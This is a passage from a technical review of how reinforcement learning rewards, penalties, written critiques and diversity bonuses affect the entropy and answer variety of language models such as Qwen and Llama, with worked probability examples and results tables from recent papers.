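| The one with probability 0.6 | 0.803 | 0.960 |
| The one with probability 0.3 | 0.939 | 0.829 |
| The one with probability 0.1 | 0.922 | 0.874 |

Penalizing the most common response lowers its score by 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, and raises the other two scores by 0.18 and 0.06. The probabilities become 0.50, 0.38 and 0.11, which are more even than before. Penalizing the rarest response gives 0.61, 0.30 and 0.09, which are less even. Rewards have the opposite effects. So punishing a learner's most common mistake makes its behavior more varied, and punishing a rare one makes it less varied.

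Published theory agrees. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derived an approximate rule for the average update:

change in entropy ≈ −η × Cov(log π(a), π(a) × A(a))

Here η is the step size, π(a) is the probability of response a, and A(a) is its advantage over the model's average response. Entropy falls when likely responses tend to be better than unlikely ones, and rises when they tend to be worse.

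*A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (YSS, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple threshold for separating common tokens from rare ones. It compares a token's probability with the sum of all the squared probabilities, which is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46 in the example. Penalizing a token below this threshold lowers entropy, while penalizing one above it usually raises entropy. The response with probability 0.3 is below the threshold, so penalizing it also lowered entropy.

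Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, changed the weight of feedback on certain tokens during real training. They tested the most and least probable fifths of tokens separately, in both correct and wrong answers. In correct answers, more weight on likely tokens made entropy fall faster, and more weight on unlikely tokens raised it. The effects were reversed in wrong answers.

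The theory is less reliable for step-by-step prediction. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance and the change in entropy followed very similar curves in a run with Qwen2.5-7B. But *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found generally weak correlations between the two. The paper suggests that the theory assumes a simpler method of adjusting the model than developers actually use.

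In practice, entropy usually falls. When Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models from four families without measures to preserve entropy, it dropped toward zero. On average, 73 percent of the drop and 76 percent of the performance improvement came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. The covariance stayed positive for most of training because a reasonably good model's likely answers are more often right than its unlikely ones.

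Penalizing mistakes should therefore raise entropy early in training, when many of the model's most probable responses are wrong. As the model improves, its remaining mistakes are increasingly improbable responses, and penalizing them should begin to lower entropy.

### Why the sign alone can't explain the difference

The same formula poses a problem for Zhu and colleagues' explanation. Suppose the responses with probabilities 0.6 and 0.3 are both correct and the one with 0.1 is wrong. The table shows how each update changes the three scores. The factor π_s already accounts for how often each response comes up, so the changes can be added.

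| Update | Score of the 0.6 response | Score of the 0.3 response | Score of the 0.1 response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward the 0.6 response | +0.24 | −0.18 | −0.06 |
| Reward the 0.3 response | −0.18 | +0.21 | −0.03 |
| Both rewards together | +0.06 | +0.03 | −0.09 |
| Penalize the 0.1 response | +0.06 | +0.03 | −0.09 |

The last two rows will always be identical. Probabilities add up to 1, so making correct responses more likely makes wrong ones less likely by the same amount. Averaged over all possible responses, reward-only and penalty-only training therefore push a model in the same direction.

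The difference that Zhu and colleagues found must therefore come from how training works in practice, most likely from chance. The model learns from only eight answers per problem. Suppose it has two correct solutions to a problem, uses each half the time, and no longer makes mistakes. Penalty-only training would then stop changing the model. Under reward-only training, a chance split of five to three would make one solution more likely, and over many rounds the model could stop using the other, just as a COACH agent could under constant praise.

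Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for this account in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They followed Zhu and colleagues' setup and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through the MATH problems, with rewards and penalties together. The share of training spent on problems that the model got right at least seven times out of eight rose from 16 to 64 percent. On two harder tests, the average pass@256 fell from 79.7 percent for the base model to 75.2 percent after the fifth pass and 70.6 percent after the twentieth. About half of this drop came after the fifth pass, a period in which pass@1 rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent.

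They also trained separate versions of the model on problems grouped by how often it already solved them. Training on problems where all eight answers had failed raised pass@256 above the base model's on hard tests. Training on problems with higher success rates tended to lower pass@256, and the drop grew with the success rate. A model trained only on rewards learns nothing from a problem where every answer fails, and one trained only on penalties learns nothing from a problem where every answer succeeds. Zhu and colleagues' result may therefore depend as much on which problems a model learns from as on whether it is rewarded or penalized.

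If so, rewards should do less damage when they shrink as a problem becomes easy. YSS and colleagues designed a reward-only method in which a correct answer earns 1 minus the share of correct answers in its group, so a problem the model always solves has no effect. In tests with three families of models, it matched or beat GRPO and two of its variants in both accuracy and pass@k. But it was compared only with other trained models, so the tests don't show that it keeps everything the base model could do.

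Even the average update from penalizing only errors somewhat narrows the choice among correct answers. For example, a model might give correct answers A and B with probabilities 0.4 and 0.3, and a wrong answer C with probability 0.3. If training follows the average update in many small steps until C's probability falls to 1 percent, A's share of the correct answers grows from 57 to 72 percent. This is another illustrative calculation, and it treats the three scores as independently adjustable, which they aren't in a real model.

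In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) explicitly aim to remove only errors. Their target is the base model with its wrong answers filtered out and the relative probabilities of its correct answers unchanged. They argue that standard reinforcement learning penalizes a model heavily for giving answers outside this target but hardly at all for leaving out parts of it, so the model settles on a few safe solutions. Their method can be adjusted between that behavior and the opposite one, in which the model covers every solution but makes more errors. On proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, settings that favored coverage gave the best pass@256 of any method they compared, but somewhat lower pass@1.

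### How well the result has held up

Tang and colleagues dispute the claim that penalties alone are enough. They trained three models on a different set of mathematics problems, for 300 steps each. Like Zhu and colleagues, they found that rewards alone reduced entropy and penalties alone largely maintained it. Rewards also shortened answers, while penalties lengthened them.

The effects on reasoning depended on the model:

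- **Qwen2.5-Math-7B**, which had seen a lot of mathematical reasoning before, improved with either kind of feedback alone, but improved more with both. Penalty-only training only matched a standard algorithm on pass@32.
- **Qwen3-8B-Base** made no steady progress with penalties alone and eventually produced garbled text. With rewards alone, it learned to guess answers without working them out.
- **DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B**, which had already learned from a stronger reasoning model's answers, got worse with either kind alone.

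Tang and colleagues attribute the garbled text to how penalties work. Each penalty moves probability from likely tokens to others, and when nothing reinforces good answers, some of that probability eventually reaches tokens that make no sense.

The two teams' results conflict less than they appear to. Zhu and colleagues report that performance declines after hundreds of steps of penalty-only training, and they suggest using it as a warm-up. Tang and colleagues appear to have made about 16 updates from each batch of answers, compared with about 4 in the earlier experiment, so more of their penalties fell on answers that the model had already become less likely to give. The length of training and the outdated answers could both explain some of the harm, but neither explains why penalty-only training worked so much better for Qwen2.5-Math-7B than for the other two models.

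Weighted-REINFORCE, which uses both rewards and penalties, did better than penalties alone. In Tang and colleagues' tests, it beat GRPO on all three models, with average scores of 37.4 against 35.0, 45.3 against 42.5, and 60.9 against 58.9. When they varied the balance on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, giving penalties twice the weight of rewards worked best. The more useful lesson from Zhu and colleagues' work seems to be that penalties deserve more weight than they usually get, but a model still needs some reinforcement of what it does right.

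Even the compromise, Weighted-REINFORCE, only partly protects a model's range on harder problems. On OlympiadBench, Chen and colleagues measured a pass@256 of 78.5 percent for the base model, 68.7 percent after ordinary training and 74.6 percent after Weighted-REINFORCE, which therefore prevented more than half of the loss.

Later work has mostly confirmed the effect on entropy and the danger of training on penalties alone. *EAPO* (2026) repeated the comparison on open-ended questions with Qwen3-8B and again found that rewards lowered entropy and penalties raised it. YSS and colleagues found that a smaller model from another family, SmolLM3-3B, learned quickly from penalties alone and then collapsed.

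They also trained that model separately with rewards or penalties on only likely or only unlikely tokens, and found that penalties can fail in two opposite ways. When they penalized only likely tokens, entropy rose until the model wrote random, irrelevant text. When they penalized only unlikely tokens, the model often improved at first, then became confident and repetitive. Rewarding only likely tokens was stable but soon stopped helping, and rewarding only unlikely tokens also ended in random text.

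High entropy does not guarantee useful variety. A model that writes gibberish has very high entropy, but none of its variety is acceptable. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) reports that training was consistently more stable when updates predicted to raise entropy were blocked. In runs already prone to collapse, blocking the updates that lower entropy made them collapse sooner.

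Two other papers suggest more selective penalties. In a simple simulated task, *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* (2026) traced collapse to penalties on responses far from the learner's current behavior. Removing or limiting these penalties prevented the collapse, while removing penalties on nearby responses made little difference. *ResRL* (2026) tries to protect what wrong answers share with correct ones by confining each penalty to the features they don't share. Without this limit, a mistake in the last line of an otherwise sound solution leads to a penalty on every line, because the checker evaluates only the final answer. The model may then become less likely to use a good method because of one arithmetic mistake, which is a direct risk to acceptable diversity.

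### When every answer fails

Under GRPO, one of the most widely used reinforcement learning algorithms for language models, a model that fails every attempt at a problem learns nothing from those attempts, so the failures don't make its behavior more varied. Animals, by contrast, tend to vary their behavior more when rewards stop, at least for a while.

GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, compares each answer with the others that the model gave to the same problem:

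advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. If one of eight answers is correct, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. If seven are correct, each gets +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65. If all eight are wrong or all eight are correct, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

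Groups in which every answer fails or every answer succeeds are common. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a group of G answers will all fail or all succeed with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ, which is 66 percent for G = 4 and p = 0.1. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) logged 800 groups of four answers while training Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Every answer was wrong in 55 percent of the groups and right in another 14.5 percent, so the model learned nothing from more than two-thirds of them.

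The analogy fails for GRPO because extinction depends on past reward. A rat in extinction used to earn food by pressing a lever and no longer does. GRPO compares answers only with others given at the same moment, so it makes no difference whether the model has ever solved the problem before. PPO is a little closer to the animal case because it trains a second model to predict how well an answer will do. If the prediction is a 50 percent chance of success and all the answers fail, each falls short by half a point and becomes less likely. On a problem the model has never solved, the prediction would be near zero and another failure would change little, just as a rat that never earned food has no rewarded habit to extinguish.

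Developers can make a model learn from a group of answers that are all wrong by giving each wrong answer a fixed score of −1, without subtracting the group average. Nie and colleagues compared this method with a version of GRPO on the GSM8K problems. The base model solved 25.5 percent of the test problems. On average over seven runs, GRPO raised this to 28.4 percent and fixed scores raised it to 73.8 percent. The gap was much smaller with groups of eight answers, which are less often all wrong. GRPO then reached 81.7 percent and fixed scores 85.8 percent.

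They also proved that penalizing groups in which every answer is wrong increases, on average, the chance that a group will contain at least one correct answer. This happens because making wrong answers less likely must make correct ones more likely.

It is less clear how much new ability this produced. Fixed scores raised pass@1 by 11.9 points but pass@100 by only 2.2, so the model mostly needed fewer attempts to find solutions it could already reach. The base model's score was also low for its size, and some of the gain may have come from learning to present answers in the expected format. Chen and colleagues found that a more lenient rule about where the answer appears raised their base model's scores on every test.

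Their own experiment with problems where all eight answers had failed is the closest thing here to extinction, and the model did come to solve more problems within 256 attempts. But every answer received a penalty of −1, whereas extinction only withholds the reward. The prediction from animals holds for these models only if the developer sets up training so that failure makes the model less likely to repeat what it has just tried.

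Many developers instead discard such groups. Cui and colleagues filtered out problems where every answer was right or every answer was wrong, and *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes a popular GRPO variant that replaces such problems with ones that have mixed results. This saves computing time, but the model then doesn't learn from problems it can't yet solve. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that GRPO performed worse when a larger share of problems received no correct answers, with a correlation of −0.86. The correlation doesn't show that the missing updates caused the worse performance, because a weaker model will also fail more problems completely.

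Partial credit causes a different problem. *CoRPO* (2025) points out that if wrong answers can receive different scores, GRPO rewards the least bad of them. If seven answers score −1 and one scores −0.5, the last is above average and becomes more likely, although it is still wrong. A group of entirely wrong answers can therefore push the model toward one particular mistake, whereas an animal in extinction gets no reward for any response.

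*Leveraging Error Diversity in Group Rollouts for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that training improved a model's performance much more on problems where it gave many different wrong answers than on problems where it kept making the same mistake. Different wrong answers generally came from different lines of reasoning, so the model had others to try when one failed. Variety among errors may therefore be useful during training, even though it is useless in a finished answer. Penalizing wrong answers can't give the model a line of reasoning it lacks, but a written critique might.

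Lost solutions can be just as hard to recover. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) notes that once a valid way of reasoning becomes rare enough, it stops appearing among the sampled answers, and changing how the developer scores those answers can't directly bring it back. By contrast, when a pigeon's latest response stops earning food, its older responses tend to return without help. The paper's remedy is to store earlier solutions and train the model on one again when it has become much less likely to use that solution than the base model was.

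## Language models trained with written critiques

A written critique can identify the step where an answer went wrong, so it might teach a model more than a score can. Its effect on the variety of the model's answers may depend on whether the critic recommends a particular repair, which could lead every revision to the same solution, or only explains the error and leaves the model to choose a repair.

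### How a critique becomes a training signal

A critique is text, so developers have to convert it into a change in the model's probabilities. Usually, the model answers a question, a critic comments on the answer, and the model revises it in response. Developers then train the model so that the revision becomes more likely when the model sees only the original question.

In early versions of this training, people wrote the critiques. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned models on revisions the models had written in response to human feedback. More recent methods use reinforcement learning, so the model keeps producing new answers and revisions as it improves.

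In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B with critiques from a much larger model, Qwen3-235B. Users want a good first answer and usually don't write critiques, so the model has to do well without them. When the researchers simply rewarded both first answers and revisions, the model learned to revise, but its first answers hardly improved. On a set of logic puzzles, 35 percent of its first answers were right, compared with 37 percent after ordinary GRPO. Training the model to give its revised answers on the first try raised this to 80 percent. In a separate comparison, the method worked less well when the critiques were limited to whether the answer was correct.

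One technical choice in this method affects variety. Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, and the model gives each 5 percent of the time. After reading critiques, it gives A in 80 percent of its revisions and B in 20 percent. Training on the revisions as they come would reinforce A four times as often as B, although the model had no preference between them before the critic commented. Researchers can cancel this effect by multiplying each revision's influence by

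P(revision | question) / P(revision | question, first answer and critique)

The ratio is 0.05/0.80, or 0.0625, for A and 0.05/0.20, or 0.25, for B, so both answers get the same total reinforcement. But over the many tokens of a long answer, these ratios become so uneven that training becomes unstable. Song and colleagues got better results without them, so their model probably picks up any preference the critic introduces. They also trained models on creative writing, where the average quality score on one test was 8.8 out of 10, compared with 6.8 after GRPO, but these scores don't measure whether the stories became more alike.

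### Problems that a model always fails

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, add critiques to GRPO in a method they call Critique-GRPO. They began with models that had stopped improving under ordinary rewards. One of these, Qwen2.5-7B-Base, still failed all four attempts at 29 percent of its 4,000 training problems. The researchers returned each failed answer to the model with one of three critiques and asked it to try again:

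- **Verdict only.** A fixed sentence stated that the solution was incorrect.
- **Verdict and answer.** The same sentence also gave the correct final answer.
- **Step-by-step critique.** GPT-4o went through the solution, discussed its errors and ended with a verdict.

The table shows the percentage of these persistently failed problems that each model solved in at least one revision.

| Model | Problems it persistently failed | Repaired after verdict only | Repaired after verdict and answer | Repaired after step-by-step critique |
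| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 29.07 | 7.05 | 6.88 | 55.37 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 17.18 | 11.21 | 12.23 | 66.96 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.75 | 8.67 | 10.67 | 20.00 |

Step-by-step critiques helped more than the other kinds of feedback in every case. They helped Qwen3-8B least, probably because it had failed only about 150 problems and these were very hard. Giving the answer helped hardly more than giving the verdict alone, which is puzzling because the model could have copied the answer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an answer without an explanation offers little guidance.

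A second attempt can also succeed by luck. Giving only the verdict is a rough check on this, because it adds little except another attempt, and models given only the verdict repaired far fewer problems. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) reports a more direct check with AI agents. With the same computing budget, agents that revised their work after a critique gained substantially more reward than agents that just tried again.

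During training with Critique-GRPO, the model writes seven answers to each problem and uses critiques to revise them only if all seven are wrong. The training group then consists of the seven answers and one revision, a correct one if there is any. A correct revision gives GRPO something to learn from, because the group no longer contains only wrong answers.

Qwen2.5-7B-Base averaged 47.1 percent across eight tests after training with step-by-step critiques, compared with 41.2 percent after ordinary GRPO. Training with the verdict alone brought it to 44.6 percent, more than half of the improvement, even though verdicts had seldom led to a corrected answer in the earlier experiment. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from other parts of the method. Zhang and colleagues added these parts one at a time. Including a randomly chosen revision raised the average by only 0.6 points, and giving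 extra weight to tokens in the revision to which the model assigned low probability raised it by another 3.1.

### Learning from a group of failures

*Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces GOLF, a training method that gives a model all its failed answers to a problem together, with a critique of each, before it writes a new one. One failed answer may contain a useful step that another lacks, and showing the model several failures may help it avoid repeating them.

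They tested this idea on 500 mathematics problems that Qwen3-8B had failed four times. The model made four revisions per problem under each condition. The last column of the table follows from the other two.

| What the model saw | Problems solved at least once | Correct revisions | Correct revisions per solved problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A statement that its answer was wrong | 0% | 0% | – |
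| Its other failed answers | 18.8% | 6.7% | 1.4 |
| A critique of its answer | 27.6% | 17.0% | 2.5 |
| Both | 30.4% | 17.6% | 2.3 |

When a critique led to a correct revision, it usually did so more than once in four attempts. Other failed answers led to more scattered successes. Huang and colleagues suggest that these answers broaden the model's search without fixing specific errors, which is consistent with the results. But the average of 2.5 correct revisions doesn't show whether the model found different solutions or repeated the same one.

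GOLF also adds a successful revision to the training group only when all the first answers fail, and it trains the model to revise as well as to answer. Adding revisions to every group worked much worse. On open-ended chat tasks, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 50.2 points after GOLF and 40.9 after Critique-GRPO. Leaving out the critiques reduced GOLF's score by 18.9 percent, and leaving out the other failed answers reduced it by 12.2 percent.

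Pooling might make the revisions less varied. In Critique-GRPO, each revision starts from a different failed answer, whereas in GOLF, all the revisions start from the same collection and the model is prompted to combine the best parts. The revisions could therefore be similar even if the collection contains many different ideas.

### Higher entropy and more solved problems

Critique-GRPO and GOLF both kept entropy higher than training on rewards alone. Under ordinary GRPO, the entropy of Qwen2.5-7B-Base fell sharply and approached zero. Under Critique-GRPO, it peaked several times in the first 200 steps and then declined, but generally stayed higher than under GRPO. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the peaks occurred when revisions differed greatly from first answers, and that entropy fell as the model learned to produce answers like those revisions directly. GOLF kept Llama 3.1 8B's entropy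 well above the baseline on chat tasks, with repeated surges.

The pass@k results also look good. Zhang and colleagues tested a version in which Qwen3-8B critiqued its own answers with access to the correct ones. It beat GRPO on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at values of k from 1 to 256. On AIME 2024, it led by 10 to 16.7 percentage points (three to five of the 30 problems) for k between 1 and 4. GOLF's version of Qwen3-8B beat both GRPO and the starting model on AIME 2025 and another competition test, AMC 2023, at values of k up to 128, by a margin that grew with k.

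Huang and colleagues conclude that GOLF makes exploration more diverse and helps the model find more correct lines of reasoning. GOLF clearly helped the model solve more problems within k attempts (pass@k), even at large k, where ordinary training often fails to help. But the critiques in its mathematics training contained only the correct answer and a statement that the model's answer was wrong, so the pass@k result is not evidence about written explanations. The entropy result comes from a different model on different tasks.

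Higher entropy also doesn't show that a model has kept its acceptable alternatives. In the hypothetical example below, C is a common wrong answer, and A and B are equally good. A critic could steer every revision toward A, or could leave the model free to choose A or B.

| Stage of training | C | A | B | Entropy | Effective number of acceptable answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 2.00 |
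| Critic favors A, partway | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.83 | 1.32 |
| Critic favors A, end | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 1.15 |
| Critic leaves the choice open, partway | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.04 | 2.00 |
| Critic leaves the choice open, end | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.78 | 2.00 |

Entropy rises at first under both critics because the model is replacing a habitual error with something unfamiliar. If the critic favors A, entropy more than doubles while the model is losing B, then falls as A becomes habitual. Entropy under Critique-GRPO follows a similar pattern, with early peaks and a later decline. Pass@k can't distinguish the two critics either, since the model learns to solve the problem under both.

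The extra weight on unlikely tokens complicates the comparison further. In Critique-GRPO, a token with probability π in a revision gets a weight of

0.1π / (π + 0.1)²

This is 0.25 for a token with probability 0.1 and about 0.08 for one that is almost certain. Rewarding unlikely responses tends to raise entropy, whatever prompted them. GOLF uses a similar adjustment, but ordinary GRPO doesn't, so we can't tell from the entropy comparisons how much of the difference came from the critiques.

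Bad guidance can raise entropy too. When Zhang and colleagues reversed the critiques' verdicts on whether answers were correct, entropy rose sharply and performance fell. Training on a larger share of revisions also caused sudden rises in entropy and worse results, so they settled on one revision for every seven first answers. Revisions by a weaker model produced higher entropy than self-critique but a lower average score, 65.6 percent against 68.1. They concluded that the quality of exploration matters more than the amount.

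These methods may still do little harm to acceptable diversity. A model that never solves a problem has no correct answers to lose, so even one repair is an improvement. But a model can fail seven times on a problem it sometimes solves. If it succeeds 10 percent of the time, it will fail seven attempts in a row about 48 percent of the time. A frequently suggested repair could then displace correct solutions the model occasionally found. The model might also start using the critic's preferred method on problems it could already solve in other ways.

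### Describing the error or supplying the answer

A critique that only describes an error should preserve acceptable diversity better than one that supplies an answer. In mathematics, though, most problems have only one correct final answer, so the relevant variety is usually in the method. Telling a model that the answer is 7/25 leaves the method open, while recommending a formula restricts it. The most detailed critiques may therefore be the most useful for repairing a solution but also the most likely to narrow the model's choice of method.

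The step-by-step critiques in Critique-GRPO often did more than describe errors, and GPT-4o was given the correct answer when it wrote them. In one example, the problem is to find the angle at the tip of a cone containing a sphere whose surface area equals the area of the cone's base. The critique identifies a wrong equation, recommends a formula for the radius of a circle inside a triangle, and gives the final answer. The recommended method works, but a shorter one uses the angle between the base and the side, because the tangent of half that angle is 1/2. A model trained on many revisions that follow such advice might never find the shorter method.

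Zhang and colleagues also put complete expert solutions into the critiques. They expected a large benefit but didn't find one. The models tended to state the correct answer with a concluding sentence instead of working through the steps. Evidently, supplying a solution can make a model less likely to reason through a problem.

Critiques can improve a model's score even when the critic hasn't seen the correct answer. Qwen3-8B averaged 66.1 percent when it critiqued and judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones, compared with 68.1 percent when it saw them and 63.8 percent under ordinary GRPO. Developers could therefore withhold the answer from the critic and keep part of the gain. This might help preserve variety, although a critic that doesn't know the answer can still favor one method.

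A less obvious risk in GOLF's chat training is that the critic's advice could pull many different responses to a request toward the same content. Each of the thousands of requests has a single reference answer from GPT-4o, and the critic compares every response with it. The critic is told not to mention or copy the reference, but it suggests improvements after making that comparison. The model's reward also depends on whether its response beats the reference.

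These models also rewrite the whole answer after a critique, so the critic has more influence over parts that were already good than a teacher does when correcting a single verb in a pupil's work.

Song and colleagues tested another approach that could reduce variety less. They rewarded the model for its answers and revisions as usual, but also trained it to predict the critic's comments. First-answer accuracy on the logic puzzles rose to 88 percent, even higher than when they trained the model on its revisions. Learning to predict an objection doesn't directly favor any one way of answering it, though critiques that recommend a solution could still teach the model to prefer that solution.

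### Human critics, several critics and open-ended tasks

The critics in these experiments were models or rules. Zhang and colleagues used fixed sentences, GPT-4o, several other models and the learner itself. Both Huang and colleagues and Song and colleagues used Qwen3-235B. For some tasks, GOLF used programs that checked requirements such as the number of different words in a response. The results may not apply to human critics. A single model is likely to give similar advice about thousands of answers, while a group of people might recommend different repairs, which would keep more alternatives in use. But people could also favor the same familiar solutions, as raters favor familiar text.

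Adding critics doesn't necessarily help. In *Counterfactual Self-Questioning for Stable Policy Optimization in Language Models*, Parab (2026) trained small models to question their own solutions with one, two or three critics, all copies of the learner. For Llama 3.2 1B, accuracy on school mathematics problems was about 33 percent without critics, a little over 35 percent with one or two, and 33.4 percent with three. The critiques disagreed 41 percent of the time with two critics and 68 percent with three. A single critic found the first wrong step in 58 percent of cases. At least one critic found it in 74 percent of cases with two critics and 69 percent with three.

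Parab concludes that some disagreement among critics is useful but too much makes training unstable. But the differences in accuracy are small, and copies of one model are a poor substitute for critics with different knowledge and tastes. The disagreement rates measure variation in the critiques, not the answers, so they can't show whether adding critics made the learner's solutions more varied.

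Critiques can increase variety on an open-ended task, at least when the model reads them while answering. In *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments* (2026), AI systems generated scientific hypotheses with different numbers of critique rounds. An AI judge found that repeated runs never diverged without critique, but that 58 to 76 percent did after one round. The systems conceded 61 percent of the critics' demands, so they weren't just ignoring the critiques. But the paper doesn't establish that the changes improved the hypotheses, and training on the revisions might remove the variety again by making some of them habitual.

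*Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026) found that refining every research idea left more duplicates than refining a chosen subset. The original pool already contained many similar ideas, and selecting varied ones first avoided refining some of the near-copies. The difference in duplicates therefore doesn't necessarily mean that refinement made the ideas converge.

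The timing of human involvement may matter as much as its content. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) examines how involving people at different stages of an otherwise automated writing process affects creativity and diversity. An AI system that later rewrites the text might remove a person's unusual suggestion, so a human critic who comments early could have less lasting influence than one who comments last.

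The training results for Critique-GRPO and GOLF don't show how varied the correct revisions were, or whether that variety survived training. To find out, researchers could give the same wrong answers to critics who only describe errors and to critics who recommend fixes, then train a separate model on each set of revisions. They would need to compare the correct answers each model gives to the same question, using tasks with several good answers. Repeating the experiment with one human critic and then with several would show whether having several critics helps keep the answers varied.

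## Language models rewarded for varied answers

Page and Neuringer made pigeons' behavior more varied by making food depend on variety. Since 2025, several teams have used a similar method with language models, rewarding both variety and quality. These models usually give more varied answers than models trained for quality alone, and often better ones. The kind of variety depends on how the designers measured it.

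### Multiplying quality by distinctness

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, introduced a method called DARLING. The model writes eight answers to each prompt, and a reward model or a program scores their quality. A classifier then compares the answers in pairs and decides whether the two say essentially the same thing. In a group of n answers,

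distinctness = (number of other answers that differ from this one) / (n − 1)

reward = quality × distinctness

In their example, a model writes four short jokes about programming, two of which play on the double meaning of "bug". Each bug joke differs from two of the other three, so its distinctness is 2/3. The remaining two jokes each differ from all the others, so their distinctness is 1. If all four are equally funny, each bug joke receives a third less reward than each of the other two.

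They trained two Llama models on 10,000 requests from real chatbot users. In the table, the win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the model's answer to one from GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for length. The last column is the average number of distinct answers per prompt on NoveltyBench, a test whose prompts call for varied answers.

| Model | Training | Win rate (%) | Distinct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
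| Llama 3.1 8B | None added | 31.9 | 5.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Quality only (GRPO) | 48.7 | 2.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Quality only, adjusted GRPO | 52.6 | 2.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DARLING | 55.2 | 5.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None added | 44.6 | 2.95 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Quality only (GRPO) | 73.3 | 2.31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | DARLING | 80.4 | 4.26 |

The adjusted version of GRPO is the fairer comparison because DARLING, unlike ordinary GRPO, doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. Dropping that division alone accounts for more than half of the smaller model's gain in win rate over ordinary GRPO, but very little of its gain in variety.

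The variety scores probably overstate DARLING's benefit somewhat, because the classifier used in training and the one used in the test learned from the same human judgments. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports a retest with other measures, in which training Qwen3-8B with DARLING on the same kind of requests raised the average semantic distance between answers from 0.16 to 0.23. The gain therefore seems real, though smaller than the variety scores indicate.

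In mathematics, a wrong answer scores 0 however unusual it is, so only correct solutions can score higher for being distinct. Similarly, Mook and colleagues' rats had to vary their sequences but always begin with two presses of the right-hand lever. On four sets of competition problems, Qwen3-4B-Base reached a pass@1 of 26.9 percent when trained with DARLING, compared with 23.4 percent with GRPO. Its pass@128 was 61.0 percent with DARLING and 53.4 percent with GRPO. For the 14-billion-parameter version, pass@128 was 70.2 percent with DARLING and 60.0 percent with GRPO.

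### Bonuses for rare answers and penalties for repeated ones

Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) looked only at final answers in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*. They found that as a model settles on its answers to problems it has solved, it also tries fewer different answers to problems it hasn't. By the end of training, the model had solved fewer of the practice problems than the untrained model did in the same number of attempts. The models gave fewer than 50 different final answers per problem on average, even over many attempts, so a program can count them.

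Their first design adds a bonus for answers that have been rare throughout training. If the model has given answer a to question x a total of N times,

bonus = min(1, 1/√N)

so an answer earns 1 the first time, 0.5 the fourth and 0.1 the hundredth. The researchers multiplied this by 0.1 or 0.2 before adding it to the main learning signal.

The bonus helped models solve more training problems but didn't reliably improve their test scores. Song and colleagues suspect that the bonus kept sending models back to answers already shown to be wrong, so they subtracted a constant from it. With a constant of 0.5, the adjustment raises an answer's reward until its fourth appearance and lowers it afterwards. They switch the adjustment off when every answer in a group is correct, because otherwise the model would lose reward for being reliably right.

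Their second design ignores history and penalizes repetition within the current group of n answers:

penalty = −(number of other answers in the group that match this one) / n

The table gives the results at the end of training, averaged over three runs and four sets of test problems. Llama 3.1 8B was trained on the MATH problems and Qwen2.5-7B-Base on a harder set.

| Reward | Llama pass@1 | Llama pass@32 | Qwen pass@1 | Qwen pass@32 |
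| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness only | 21.5 | 39.5 | 39.9 | 58.0 |
| With bonus for rare answers | 23.3 | 42.5 | 39.2 | 58.0 |
| With bonus minus a constant | 22.8 | 41.7 | 41.9 | 58.9 |
| With penalty for repetition | 23.8 | 42.6 | 41.2 | 59.4 |

These gains are small, and they only slowed the loss of range. Llama's pass@32 peaked at about 47 percent with or without the repetition penalty, then fell to 42.6 percent with it and 39.5 percent without it.

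The extra variety also consisted of errors. In groups of eight answers, the Qwen model gave about 2.3 different final answers to problems it had already solved, whichever method was used. On unsolved problems, the repetition penalty raised the number from 4.8 to 5.4. Varied errors may help during training, but they don't add to acceptable diversity. A count of final answers also can't show whether the model kept several ways of reaching the right one.

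### Dividing reward by frequency

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, start from the fact that a common answer gets reinforced more often simply because it comes up more often. Their remedy divides an answer's reward r by its share of the group, p:

adjusted reward = r / max(p, ε)

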